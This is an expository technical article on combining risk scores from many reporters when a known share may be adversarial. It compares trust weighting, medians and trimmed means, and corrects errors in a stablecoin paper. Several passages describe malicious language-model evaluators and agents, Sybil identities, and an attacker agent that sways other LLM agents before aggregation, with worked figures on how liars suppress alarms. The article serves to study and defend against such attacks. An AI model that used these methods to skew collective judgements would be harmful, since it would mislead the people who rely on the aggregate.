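# Combining risk reports from many agents when a known share may be adversarial

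## The problem of collecting risk reports from agents that may lie

Robust aggregation of risk reports is the task of turning many agents' judgements of a danger into one estimate when some of those agents may be lying. Statisticians, signal-processing engineers and computer-security researchers have all worked on it, mostly under different names. Each agent sends a risk signal, here a number from 0 (no danger) to 1 (certain danger), to a central party called the aggregator. The aggregator combines the signals into a single estimate and compares it with a fixed alarm level. If the estimate passes that level, the aggregator acts, for example by warning drivers off a road or moving money into safer assets. Otherwise it does nothing.

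Some of the reporters are adversarial, meaning they want the aggregator to get this decision wrong. They may want a false alarm, so that it acts against a danger that does not exist, or a missed alarm, so that it fails to act against a real one. The aggregator is honest. It knows roughly what share of the reporters is adversarial but not which ones are, and most of the difficulty comes from not knowing this.

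### Where the problem comes up

The standard engineering case is radio. Devices without a licence for a frequency band listen for the band's licensed user, and each reports to a fusion center (the sensor literature's name for the aggregator) whether the band is busy. Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, studied a simple version in which every sensor sends a single bit. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) divides liars into malicious users, who try to cause errors in either direction, and greedy users, who always report the band as occupied and so keep everyone else off it.

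Vehicles can warn one another about potholes, congestion and accidents. *IPEK* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) simulates a network in which vehicles that witness an event grade the warnings they had received about it, and a central authority combines those grades into a trust value for each vehicle. *Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (You, Kuehlkamp and Joshi, 2026) simulates a market in which both traders and attackers send risk signals between 0 and 1, and these signals guide the reserves behind a cryptocurrency meant to hold a fixed price.

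Language models now also do this kind of reporting. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a network in which evaluator models score other models' answers from 0 to 10, and the combined score helps set the reward for whoever produced the answer. A dishonest evaluator therefore has a reason to raise some scores or lower others. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) uses five language models as jurors to score how harmful a medical AI's answers are.

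Honest reporters make mistakes in all of these settings, so a wrong report is weak evidence of bad intent. In Abasıkeleş-Turgut's simulation, for example, a vehicle is more likely to misperceive an event the further away it is. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) puts malfunctioning and malicious language-model agents in a single class because the other agents cannot tell them apart. Whether an error was deliberate hardly matters for the quality of the estimate, since a wrong number does the same damage either way, but it matters a good deal once the aggregator starts excluding or punishing reporters.

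### What the adversary can do

The technical literature calls an adversarial reporter Byzantine, after a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan of attack although some of them are traitors. Such a reporter can send any report, regardless of what it observed. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) gives the example of five judges scoring an athlete. Some of the judges may have taken bribes, and whoever designs the scoring rule does not know whether the briber wants the score higher or lower.

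Researchers make quite different assumptions about what the adversary knows and how well its agents coordinate. Kailkhura and colleagues assume that each compromised sensor attacks independently, using its own observation. In the model of You and colleagues, the adversary coordinates its agents and watches both the market and the honest agents before choosing a move, but cannot see the aggregator's trust scores. The adversaries in Guo and Kong's model know the true state of the world, see every honest report and collude. The strength of a guarantee depends on these assumptions. If the reports and the honest agents' behaviour stay the same, a defence that holds against Guo and Kong's adversary also holds against a less informed one, but a defence that has only been shown to work against independent liars may fail once they coordinate.

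Adversaries can also adapt over time. The attackers in Abasıkeleş-Turgut's simulation earn a good reputation by reporting potholes and light congestion truthfully, then lie about an accident in a school zone. Any method that judges reporters by their past has to account for this, because attackers lose almost nothing by telling the truth about trivial events.

An adversary's last power is to present many identities, each of which looks like a separate reporter. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named this practice and argued that it is always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal and how well coordinated the participants are. If each faulty participant can present *g* identities, a system that tolerates a fraction φ of faulty identities tolerates only a fraction φ/*g* of faulty participants. With three identities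 each, a tolerance of 30 percent falls to about 10 percent.

This is a practical worry for software agents. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that many agents maintain together, puts the marginal cost of another agent identity near zero. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined a public reputation registry for AI agents on three blockchains. The median cost of posting a review was about five and a half cents on one chain and less than half a cent on the other two. They flagged 73.5, 59.2 and 90.6 percent of the reviewers on the three chains as Sybils. Their test looks for reviewers whose wallets were first funded from the same source, which suggests coordination but doesn't prove it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) report that security researchers could find only around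 17,000 people behind the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Running many agents is not fraud in itself, but counting each one as an independent source would badly mislead an aggregator.

### What it means to know the fraction

The adversarial fraction (ρ) is the number of adversarial reporters divided by the total number of reporters. A known ρ gives the aggregator the number of adversarial reporters, or at least an upper limit on it. With 20 reporters and ρ = 0.2, four are adversarial. They could be any of 4,845 possible groups of four, and ρ alone gives no reason to favour any one group over another.

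Authors differ on how exact this knowledge is. Abrardo, Barni and colleagues (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Optimum Decision Fusion in the Presence of Byzantines*, work through several cases, among them an aggregator that knows the exact number of adversaries, one that knows only the expected number, and one that knows only that they make up less than half. You and colleagues assume a ceiling of 0.3, partly on the ground that controlling more agents than that would cost too much. (Whatever the source of the figure, there are mathematical limits on how large ρ can be before no method helps.)

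Kailkhura and colleagues suggest that the aggregator could learn the adversarial fraction by watching the reports over time, though they don't describe a method. That is plausible for a fixed set of sensors, but much less plausible when the set of adversaries keeps changing. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) objects to the whole approach because the compromised share of a network of language-model agents can grow while the system is running, as one agent infects another or a tampered component spreads.

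Sybil identities cause a separate problem, because the aggregator counts identities, not the people or organisations behind them. Limiting dishonest participants to 20 percent does not limit dishonest reports if each participant can register as often as it likes, so without some control on identities the aggregator can only guess ρ. Reid and colleagues recommend tying every agent identity to a verified person or organisation.

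### A running example

Suppose a danger is real and 4 of the 20 reporters are adversarial, so ρ = 0.2. The 16 honest reporters see the danger imperfectly, and their reports centre on 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The adversaries want to keep the aggregate below the alarm level of 0.60, so all four report 0, the lowest possible value.

The obvious thing for the aggregator to do is to take the plain average, which gives every reporter the same weight. This is uniform weighting, the baseline for everything that follows, and researchers often measure a defence by its influence reduction, roughly the proportional cut it makes in the adversaries' share of the total weight. On the expected values the plain average comes to

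(16 × 0.70 + 4 × 0) / 20 = 0.56.

That is below the alarm level of 0.60, so the aggregator does nothing. The honest reports alone would have given 0.70, so the adversaries lowered the estimate by 0.14. If the honest errors are independent and roughly normal, the plain average has a standard deviation of only 0.02. The alarm level is then two standard deviations above the expected estimate, and the aggregator misses the danger about 98 times in 100.

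When the honest average is 0.70, three liars are enough to bring the expected average down to 0.595, just under the alarm level of 0.60, while two would leave it at 0.63. Four adversaries who report 0 can suppress the alarm whenever the honest average is below 0.75, because four fifths of 0.75 is 0.60. If they report 1 instead, they can trigger a false alarm whenever the honest average is above 0.50. So when the honest average is between 0.50 and 0.75, a fifth of the reporters can decide whether the alarm goes off.

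Adversaries can lower the average further by registering extra identities. If each of the four registered three times, 12 of the 28 reports would be zeros and the expected average would fall to 0.40.

Reporting 0 is a crude strategy, and it looks suspicious when everyone else reports close to 0.70. It is still the natural starting point because it distorts a plain average more than any other report on this scale.

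### Catching liars and accusing honest reporters

An aggregator may want to identify adversaries as well as reduce the influence of their reports. To identify them, it usually gives each reporter a trust score from 0 to 1 and flags those who score below a threshold, τ, as adversarial. Two rates describe how well this works. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial reporters it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest reporters it flags.

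Suppose the aggregator in the running example flags five reporters, three adversarial and two honest. The TPR is 3 out of 4, or 75 percent, and the FPR is 2 out of 16, or 12.5 percent. Even with this low FPR, 40 percent of the flagged reporters are honest, because honest reporters outnumber adversarial ones four to one.

In a small group, a single reporter can also change the rates a lot. You et al. aimed for a TPR of at least 0.7 and an FPR of at most 0.1. With 4 adversaries and 16 honest reporters, that means catching at least three of the adversaries while wrongly flagging at most one honest reporter.

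Raising the threshold τ increases the rate at which liars are caught, but also the rate at which honest reporters are flagged. Neither rate measures the error in the risk estimate. An aggregator could catch three of four liars and still miss the alarm if the fourth carried enough weight.

### Two families of defence

One family keeps the average but changes the weights. If reporter *i* sends the signal *xᵢ* and has the trust score *tᵢ*, the estimate becomes

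Σ *tᵢxᵢ* / Σ *tᵢ*,

which is the plain average again when all the scores are equal. Everything depends on where the scores come from. The aggregator might look at how a reporter behaves, at how closely it agrees with the others, or at how often it has been right. It can use the scores gently, by giving doubtful reporters less weight, or harshly, by setting their weight to zero, which the sensor literature calls isolation.

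The other family of methods replaces the average with a rule that limits the effect of extreme values. The median takes the middle report. The trimmed mean discards a set number of the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. These rules work on a single round of reports and require no history or judgment of each reporter's reliability. Tian and colleagues test both families side by side, and an aggregator can also combine them.

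Both protect against false reports by reducing the effect of some reports, and since the aggregator does not know who is lying, some of those reports will be honest. In the running example, the lowest of the sixteen honest reports will typically be near 0.52, and a strict rule may well discount it. Little is lost there, because the honest reporters are all looking at the same danger and differ only by chance. The loss is much greater when honest reporters know different things. Suppose a single vehicle has driven past an accident that none of the others has reached. Its report is the only useful one, but it differs so much from the rest that it looks just like a false report. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) identifies a similar tension between robust fusion and diversity among the monitors of a financial system.

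Hospitals that train a medical model together are a real example, although they send model updates rather than risk scores. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, found that several standard robust rules discount whichever hospital's updates are the most unusual, even if that hospital has done nothing wrong. In a heart-disease collaboration of four hospitals, the rules discounted the smallest, a Swiss hospital with 6 percent of the data. In two other collaborations, the same rules tended to penalise the larger institutions.

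A known liar's report can still be useful. Abrardo and colleagues point out that if an adversarial sensor always reports the opposite of what it observes, an aggregator that knows this can reverse the report to recover the original observation, whereas discarding the report would lose that information. Reversing reports this way requires the aggregator to know which sensors are adversarial.

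## How much of the estimate the adversaries control

An aggregator that can't identify the liars can still try to give them less weight. How well this protects the estimate depends on how much weight the liars keep and what they report. These two factors are easy to confuse, and "influence" can mean different things even within a single paper.

### The adversaries' share of the weight

You and colleagues use the trust-weighted average, Σ *tᵢxᵢ* / Σ *tᵢ*, with scores that come from each agent's behaviour.

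Suppose there are *N* reporters, and write *tₐ* for the adversaries' mean trust score and *tₕ* for the honest reporters' mean. The adversaries then hold a total weight of ρ*Ntₐ* and the honest reporters hold (1 − ρ)*Ntₕ*. The adversaries' part of the whole is their weight share:

*s* = ρ*tₐ* / (ρ*tₐ* + (1 − ρ)*tₕ*).

The number of reporters has cancelled out. Dividing top and bottom by *tₕ*, and writing *r* for the ratio *tₐ*/*tₕ*, gives

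*s* = ρ*r* / (ρ*r* + 1 − ρ).

So only the ratio of the two means matters, and halving every score would not change *s*. If *r* = 1, the adversaries keep the share ρ that they have under uniform weighting. If the aggregator removes them all, *r* and *s* are both 0.

Influence reduction is the proportional cut in this share, δ = 1 − *s*/ρ. Substituting for *s* and tidying up gives

δ = (1 − ρ)(1 − *r*) / (1 − ρ + ρ*r*).

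You et al. work through a case with ρ = 0.2 and mean trust scores of 0.35 for adversaries and 0.75 for honest agents, which they call typical values. The total weights of the adversaries and the honest agents are proportional to 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07 and 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60, so *s* = 0.07/0.67 = 0.104 and δ = 0.48. In a group of 20, the four adversaries carry about as much weight as two would under uniform weighting.

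The paper presents this as an upper bound on adversarial influence, but it is an identity that holds for any mean scores the two groups have. It guarantees low influence only if something else keeps *r* low. You and colleagues also correctly point out that if trust scoring fails and every agent gets the same score, the system falls back to uniform weighting. But a worse failure is possible. If the scorer mistakes honest reporters for liars and *r* rises to 1.5, the adversaries' share rises from 20 to 27 percent, and the aggregator would have done better without a scorer.

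Solving the formula for *r* shows how well a scorer must separate the groups:

*r* = (1 − ρ)(1 − δ) / (1 − ρ(1 − δ)).

At ρ = 0.2, a 60 percent reduction requires *r* of about 0.35, and an 80 percent reduction requires about 0.17. If honest reporters average 0.75, the adversaries would have to average about 0.26 for the 60 percent reduction and about 0.125 for the 80 percent reduction. The paper's typical scores could not produce its headline reduction of 60 to 80 percent at any adversarial fraction, because δ can never exceed 1 − *r*, which is 53 percent for those scores.

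The same scorer also does less good as adversaries become more common. With *r* fixed at 0.467, as in the worked case, the figures are:

| Adversarial fraction (ρ) | Weight share (*s*) | Influence reduction (δ) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 52% |
| 10% | 4.9% | 51% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 48% |
| 30% | 16.7% | 44% |
| 50% | 31.8% | 36% |

The adversaries' odds, meaning the ratio of adversarial to honest weight, are *s*/(1 − *s*) = *r* × ρ/(1 − ρ), so trust scoring always multiplies these odds by *r*. When adversaries are rare, their odds and their share are nearly equal, so the share falls by nearly the same factor. When they are common, cutting their weight also shrinks the total weight, so their share falls less.

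The paper's second example has five Sybil identities with a trust score of 0.31 and ten honest agents with an average score of 0.75. The Sybils' share of the weight is 17.1 percent instead of 33.3 percent, a reduction of 49 percent. The scorer separates the groups better than in the first example (*r* is 0.41), but δ barely improves because a third of the identities are now adversarial.

The 33.3 percent baseline already counts all five fake identities. An attacker who had registered once and earned an ordinary honest score would hold one eleventh of the weight, or 9 percent. Even after the penalty, the extra identities therefore nearly double the attacker's weight. The defence appears to halve the attacker's influence because δ is measured against the 33.3 percent baseline.

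You et al. also use the measure η = 1 − *s*, which they describe as the factor by which adversarial influence falls. It is the honest reporters' share of the weight, which is 0.896 in the first example, up from 0.80 under uniform weighting. Reading η as a reduction would imply that the plain average cuts the adversaries' influence by 80 percent, even though it gives every reporter equal weight.

### A definition that includes the reports

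The paper's formal definition of influence reduction is different again. It multiplies each weight by the report itself, and requires that

Σ over adversaries of *tᵢxᵢ* / Σ over all reporters of *tᵢxᵢ* ≤ (1 − δ)ρ.

You et al. add that uniform weighting gives δ = 0. This fails when tried on actual attacks, although it looks reasonable because the aggregator divides the sum in the denominator by the total weight to get its estimate.

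In the running example, the four adversaries report 0. Under uniform weighting, this pulls the average from 0.70 down to 0.56 and suppresses the alarm. The definition still allows δ = 1, a perfect score that is supposed to mean the adversaries have no influence, because the numerator is 0 whatever their weights.

Now suppose there is little danger. The honest reporters all report 0.1, and a fifth of the reporters are adversaries who report 1. Under uniform weighting the adversaries' part of the sum is

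(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.71.

That is more than three and a half times ρ, so the inequality fails even for δ = 0. With trust scores of 0.35 and 0.75, the inequality still fails. The figure falls to 0.07/0.13, or 54 percent, although the weight share is still 10.4 percent.

Both results follow from a little algebra. The adversaries' fraction of the sum equals their weight share *s* multiplied by their mean report and divided by the overall estimate. The two definitions therefore agree only when the adversaries' mean report equals everyone else's, in which case they aren't moving the estimate.

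The formal definition also depends on which end of the scale means danger. If the reporters in the running example graded safety instead of risk, the honest average would be 0.30 and the adversaries would report 1. Under uniform weighting, the adversaries' share of the sum would rise from 0 to 45 percent, even though the attack would be the same.

All of the paper's worked figures, including the 48 percent, use the weight share, so the definition is probably a slip. But the paper goes on to say that a good trust mechanism should maximise δ, and a designer who maximised it as defined would do much to limit agents that exaggerate danger and little to limit agents that hide it. Influence reduction should be defined as the cut in the adversaries' weight share.

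### From weight to displacement

Even the right definition leaves out what the adversaries report. Let *xₐ* be their trust-weighted mean report and *xₕ* the honest reporters'. The estimate is *sxₐ* + (1 − *s*)*xₕ*, and the honest reports alone would have given *xₕ*. The difference between the two is

*s*(*xₐ* − *xₕ*).

The size of this difference, called the displacement, determines whether the aggregator gets the alarm right. Four adversaries who report 0.69 when honest agents report 0.70 do almost no harm, however much weight they hold.

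In the running example, the gap between the two means is 0.70. Under uniform weighting, the displacement is 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.14. With the trust scores from the worked case, it is 0.104 × 0.70, or about 0.073. The estimate therefore rises from 0.56 to about 0.63, which is above the alarm level of 0.60, so the alarm sounds. The displacement falls by 48 percent, the same as the adversaries' share of the weight, because the gap stays the same if nobody changes their report.

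The margin is small, though. If every honest reporter has a trust score of 0.75, random error in the honest reports gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 0.022. The alarm then sounds about 88% of the time, compared with about 2% under uniform weighting.

No single value of δ is safe, because the reduction in influence needed depends on how far the honest average *xₕ* is from the alarm level. Adversaries who report 0 suppress the alarm whenever *s* exceeds 1 − 0.60/*xₕ*. If the honest average is 0.70, this limit is one seventh, and a reduction of 29 percent keeps *s* below it. If the honest average is 0.62, the limit is 3.2 percent, and the reduction must be 84 percent.

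The adversaries can decide the outcome only when the honest average falls within a certain range. Under uniform weighting, that range ran from 0.50 to 0.75. With the trust scores above, it runs from about 0.55 to 0.67. Its width is *s*/(1 − *s*), so trust scoring shrinks it by exactly the factor *r* at any alarm level, as long as the whole range stays within the scale.

In *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, Ke and Avella Medina (2026) define the threshold breakdown point as the smallest share of observations that someone must change to move an estimate by a set amount. They define the *m*-sensitivity as the largest shift that changing *m* observations can produce. They also extend the idea to hypothesis tests by asking how many altered observations would reverse the result. Deciding whether to raise an alarm is much like deciding the result of such a test.

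For an honest average of 0.70 and an alarm level of 0.60, the set amount is 0.10. Under uniform weighting, three zeros among 20 reports are enough to suppress the alarm, so the threshold breakdown point is 0.15. If each liar's trust score drops to 0.35 while honest scores stay at 0.75, five zeros leave the estimate at 0.606. Suppressing the alarm then takes six, which doubles the threshold breakdown point to 0.30. This seems a more useful way to describe the defence than "48 percent", since it shows how many liars are needed to suppress the alarm.

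The attacker in Ke and Avella Medina's definition is somewhat stronger than the one in the running example, because it chooses which observations to replace. It would replace the highest honest reports first. In a typical sample of 20, replacing the top four with zeros would shift the plain average by about 0.17, compared with 0.14 when the four liars are a fixed group.

In *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Yan and Van Roy (2009) compare estimates with and without manipulators' data in systems that recommend products based on other users' ratings. They call the difference distortion and average it over many products, since the system doesn't know which product a manipulator wants to promote. For one class of algorithms, they prove that distortion shrinks as a user rates more products, because those ratings show whether the honest or the manipulated data predict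 that user better. If manipulators supply 10 percent of the ratings, a system that would otherwise predict correctly 80 percent of the time can still predict correctly 75 percent of the time by first asking each new user for at least 21 ratings.

A guarantee that holds on average over many products is a poor guide for an alarm, because an adversary may need to distort the estimate only once, on the day of the accident. Yan and Van Roy note that their guarantee doesn't protect any particular product.

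Displacement also matters more under some decision rules than others. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) measures manipulation by the gap between the decision based on the reports and the decision that would be based on the agents' true beliefs. In one of its examples, a city consults experts on the risk of a hurricane and spends on flood barriers in proportion to their average answer, so any displacement changes the spending. With a fixed alarm level, displacement changes the decision only if it moves the estimate across that level.

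The stablecoin system of You and colleagues lies between these cases. It squares the risk estimate to set how much weight simulated crises get, relative to historical data, in assessing the risk of its reserves. In the running example, the honest reports alone would give crises a weight of 0.49. The attack cuts that to 0.31 under uniform weighting and to 0.39 with trust scores.

### When the honest reports move too

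The honest average, so far treated as the fixed point for measuring displacement, can itself move. A trust scorer can shift it without any help from the adversaries by favouring some honest reporters over others. Suppose eight honest reporters send 0.62 and eight send 0.78, and the scorer gives the first group a trust score of 0.9 and the second 0.6. Their mean trust is still 0.75 and the weight share is unchanged, but the honest average falls from 0.70 to 0.684. When the estimate is close to the alarm level, that shift could matter as much as one more adversary.

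A bigger problem arises if the agents talk to one another before they report. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) studies networks of language-model agents that exchange messages over several rounds. It models each agent's opinion as a blend of its initial belief, its current opinion and its neighbours' opinions, and finds that this model fits the experiments closely. An attacker in the model never changes its opinion. Its share of the outcome is how much the group's final average opinion changes per unit change in the attacker's initial belief.

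Suppose 20 agents, one of them an attacker, all talk to one another and pay equal attention to each peer. Each honest agent ends up placing half its weight on its own initial belief and half on its peers. A plain average of the final opinions gives the attacker 5 percent of the weight, but by the formula of Abedini and colleagues, its actual share of the outcome is nearly 10 percent. If all messages pass through the attacker, as at the hub of a star-shaped network, its share is over 52 percent.

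This limits how much an aggregator can repair. If the honest agents start at 0.70 and the attacker keeps reporting 0, the honest agents in the fully connected network end at 0.665 and the average of all 20 agents is 0.632. An aggregator that then identified the attacker and set its weight to zero would get 0.665, which leaves about half the damage because the attacker has already shifted the honest agents' reports. Displacement should therefore be measured from what the honest agents would have reported if the adversaries had never communicated with them. Weight share captures displacement fully only when reporters form their judgements independently.

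### Why the reports must have limits

All of this assumes that reports stay between 0 and 1. The gap between the adversarial and honest means then cannot exceed 1, so the displacement cannot exceed *s*, and halving the adversaries' weight halves that limit.

A small share of the weight limits an adversary's influence only if the aggregator also limits the values agents can report. A single liar among 20 agents, with a trust score of 0.35 against 0.75 for the rest, holds 2.4 percent of the weight. If the aggregator accepted any number, that liar could pull the estimate from an honest average of 0.70 down to 0.10 by reporting about −24. With less weight, it could do the same by reporting a more extreme number. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) proves the general point for computers that jointly train a model by sending vectors of any length, showing that no linear combination of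 the vectors tolerates even one Byzantine sender.

Bounded reports limit how far adversaries can move the estimate. You et al. prove that their estimate stays between 0 and 1 as long as every report does, but the same is true of the plain average, and 0.56 is within that range.

The aggregator also has to enforce the limits itself. In the stablecoin system, each agent's risk signal is the average of its panic level, the relative size of its trade, and its contribution to the price deviation divided by a constant. The formula keeps the last term from going below 0 but sets no upper limit on it, so an agent that was in full panic, traded the maximum amount and pushed the price hard enough could send a signal above 1. Capping every signal at 1 before averaging across agents would prevent this.

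The limits also have to hold on the scale on which the reports are averaged. Some methods for combining probabilities average the log-odds, the logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*) for a probability *x*, instead of the probabilities. A report of 0 then becomes minus infinity, and one liar with any weight can force the combined estimate to 0. An aggregator that averages log-odds must first move any report outside a range such as 0.01 to 0.99 to the nearest endpoint.

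### The influence function

Robust statistics has its own notion of influence, which is about half a century older than the trust-scoring work. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied what amounts to the first derivative of an estimator. Start with the distribution *F* of honest reports and mix in a small fraction *t* of reports that all have the value *x*. See how far the estimate *T* moves, divide by *t*, and let *t* shrink towards zero:

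IF(*x*) = lim [*T*((1 − *t*)*F* + *t*Δₓ) − *T*(*F*)] / *t*,

where Δₓ is a distribution with all its mass at *x*. The result, now usually called the influence function, describes the effect of a small contamination at *x* per unit of contamination. Its largest absolute value over all possible *x* is the gross-error sensitivity.

For the plain average, the contaminated mean is (1 − *t*)μ + *tx*, where μ is the honest mean, so the influence function is *x* − μ. In the running example, a report of 0 has an influence of −0.70. No report between 0 and 1 has a larger influence in absolute value, so the gross-error sensitivity is 0.70.

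*Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* (2026) also gives a version for actual samples, which adds one report to a sample of *n* and multiplies the resulting change in the estimate by *n* + 1. Adding one zero to 16 honest reports with an average of 0.70 lowers the average by 0.041, and multiplying that by 17 again gives 0.70.

The influence function thus measures the effect of what a liar reports, which weight share leaves out, but it does not depend on how many liars there are. For the plain average, multiplying it by ρ gives the exact displacement, 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.14. With trust weights, the result is only approximate. The influence function becomes *r*(*x* − μ), which is −0.327 at *x* = 0, and multiplying by 0.2 predicts a displacement of 0.065, while the true figure is 0.073. The error comes from treating a fifth of the reporters as a vanishingly small fraction. An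 aggregator that knows ρ should calculate the displacement directly.

Lai and Bayraktar (2018), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators*, adapt the idea to an attacker who sees every data point and can alter all of them, subject to a limit on the total change. Their "adversarial influence function" measures how fast the error grows as that limit rises. In the running example, such an attacker could suppress the alarm by lowering each honest report by just over 0.10, about the size of an ordinary honest error, so no single report would look suspicious. They also find that the estimator least sensitive to this attack does poorly against outliers. Assuming that the adversarial fraction is known and well below one rules out this attack. That assumption is reasonable if the reporters are separate machines, but less so if an attacker can tamper with the channel they all use.

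*Privacy-preserving parametric inference* (2019) notes that if reports are unbounded, the gross-error sensitivity is infinite unless the influence function is bounded. An average with fixed weights has a bounded influence function only if the reports are bounded, whereas the median's influence function is bounded even when they are not.

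## Medians, trimmed means and the limits set by the adversarial fraction

A small share of liars can shift the median by only a limited amount, whatever numbers they send, because its influence function is bounded. In the running example, the median of the 20 reports is the average of the tenth and eleventh lowest. The four zeros fill the bottom four places, so these two are the sixth and seventh lowest honest reports. Their average is about 0.67, which is above the alarm level of 0.60, and the alarm sounds about 99 times in 100, compared with about 2 in 100 for the plain average.

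The zeros still do some harm because they shift the median down among the lower honest reports, but how low they are makes no difference. The liars would do the same damage by reporting 0.3, or −24 if the aggregator didn't enforce the limits of the scale. Even 0.60 would nearly always work, since it only has to be lower than the honest reports near the middle. So the median removes the reward for extreme lies, but liars can still shift it without looking like outliers.

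### Why trimming works

Suppose a trimmed mean discards the *k* lowest and *k* highest reports. If there are at most *f* adversaries and *k* is at least *f*, the result always lies between the lowest and highest honest reports.

To see why, take any report *v* that survives the trimming. If an honest reporter sent it, it is within the honest range. If an adversary sent it, there are at most *f* − 1 other adversaries, too few to have sent all *k* reports discarded from the bottom. At least one of those reports was honest, and it is no higher than *v*. By the same reasoning, at least one honest report discarded from the top is no lower than *v*. Every surviving report therefore lies within the honest range, and so does their average.

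At least one report must remain after trimming, so *k* must be less than half the number of reports, and the argument works only if the adversaries are a minority. The median is what remains when the aggregator trims as much as it can.

In the running example, trimming four reports from each end removes all the zeros and the four highest honest reports. The remaining 12 average about 0.66. The honest-range guarantee alone would not have ensured that the alarm went off, because honest reports typically run from about 0.52 to 0.88 and the alarm level falls inside that range. The result is much better than the guarantee because the remaining reports come mostly from the middle of the honest group.

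The usual measure of such protection is the breakdown point, the smallest adversarial fraction that can push an estimate as far as the adversary likes. If reports are unbounded, one liar can do this to a plain average, so its breakdown point is effectively zero. A trimmed mean breaks down once the liars outnumber the reports trimmed from one end, which takes five liars out of 20 if *k* is 4. The median breaks down at one half. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, notes that no estimate can do better if adding the same amount to every report always adds that amount to the estimate. Loh also calls the breakdown point a very rough notion, and it is rougher still on a scale from 0 to 1, where no estimate can be pushed to infinity. It does not measure how much damage a fifth of the reporters can do when the limit is a half.

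### How far liars can move the median

The worst-case shift follows from counting reports from the top. Suppose a share ρ of the reporters lie and all of them report low. Half of all reports lie above the median, and all of these are honest. Since honest reporters make up 1 − ρ of the total, the fraction of honest reports above the median is 1/(2(1 − ρ)). At ρ = 0.2 this is 62.5 percent, where it would be 50 percent without liars. If the honest reports follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the median lies below their centre by

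σ·Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ρ))),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a fraction of a normal distribution into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.10, as in the running example, the formula gives these shifts:

| Adversarial fraction (ρ) | Shift in standard deviations | Shift of the median | Shift of the plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.014 | 0.07 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.032 | 0.14 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.057 | 0.21 |
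| 40% | 0.97 | 0.097 | 0.28 |
| 45% | 1.34 | 0.134 | 0.32 |

The formula is for a very large group, but at ρ = 0.2 it gives 0.70 − 0.032 = 0.668, almost exactly the expected median for 20 reporters. The shift grows slowly toward infinity as ρ approaches one half, and at 49 percent it is still only about two standard deviations. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) bounds the median's error near one half by a multiple of the square root of a logarithm.

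Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, credit Peter Huber with showing in 1964 that the median has the smallest worst-case shift of any estimate that rises or falls by the same amount as the reports when they all change equally. This is because the aggregator cannot always tell where the honest reports centre. They might centre on 0.70 with a fifth of the reporters lying low, or on 0.636 with a fifth lying high, and the liars can choose their numbers so that the overall distribution of reports is identical in both cases. Any rule must then give the same answer in both, and the safest answer is the midpoint, 0.668, which is wrong by 0.032 either way.

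Recruiting more reporters doesn't help with this. For an adversarial share ρ below one fifth, the 2024 paper gives the median's squared error as roughly σ²(1/*n* + ρ²), up to a constant. The first term shrinks as the number of reporters *n* grows, but the second doesn't change. With 2,000 reporters of whom 400 lie, the median lands very close to 0.668.

An aggregator that doesn't account for the bias from adversarial reports will produce narrower confidence intervals as reports accumulate, without becoming more accurate. Fraiman and colleagues simulated normal samples in which a fifth of the observations sat four standard deviations from the true centre. They computed ordinary 95 percent confidence intervals from a robust estimate that lies between the mean and the median. The intervals contained the true centre 82 percent of the time with 20 observations, 45 percent with 50, 8 percent with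 100 and 0 percent with 200.

Knowing ρ lets the aggregator allow for the shift, but it must still choose which kind of error to accept. Suppose ρ is 0.2, σ is 0.10 and the median is 0.62. Sampling error aside, the honest average could be anywhere from about 0.59 to 0.65, so the aggregator cannot be sure that it is above the alarm level of 0.60. If missing a danger would be worse than a false alarm, the aggregator could sound the alarm when the median reaches 0.568. Adversaries could then no longer hide a danger that honest reporters rate above 0.60, but they could cause a false alarm whenever the honest average was above about 0.54.

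All these shifts are proportional to σ, so the median protects well only when honest reporters roughly agree. Suppose that nine of the 16 honest reporters say 0.9 and seven say 0.3, for an honest average of 0.64. If the four adversarial reporters all say 0, the median falls to 0.3, the plain average to 0.51 and the trimmed mean to 0.55. The median does worst here because its middle position falls in the gap between two honest groups, so a few liars can move it from one group to the other.

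### What the median costs when nobody lies

When every reporter is honest and the reports are normally distributed, the median is less precise than the plain average. In large samples, the variance of an estimate is the average squared value of its influence function, divided by the number of reports. For the plain average, that average squared influence is σ², the variance of the reports. For the median, Loh gives the influence of every report as plus or minus 1/(2*h*), where *h* is the density of reports at the centre. For a normal distribution, this squares to πσ²/2, so the median's variance is about 1.57 times that of the plain average.

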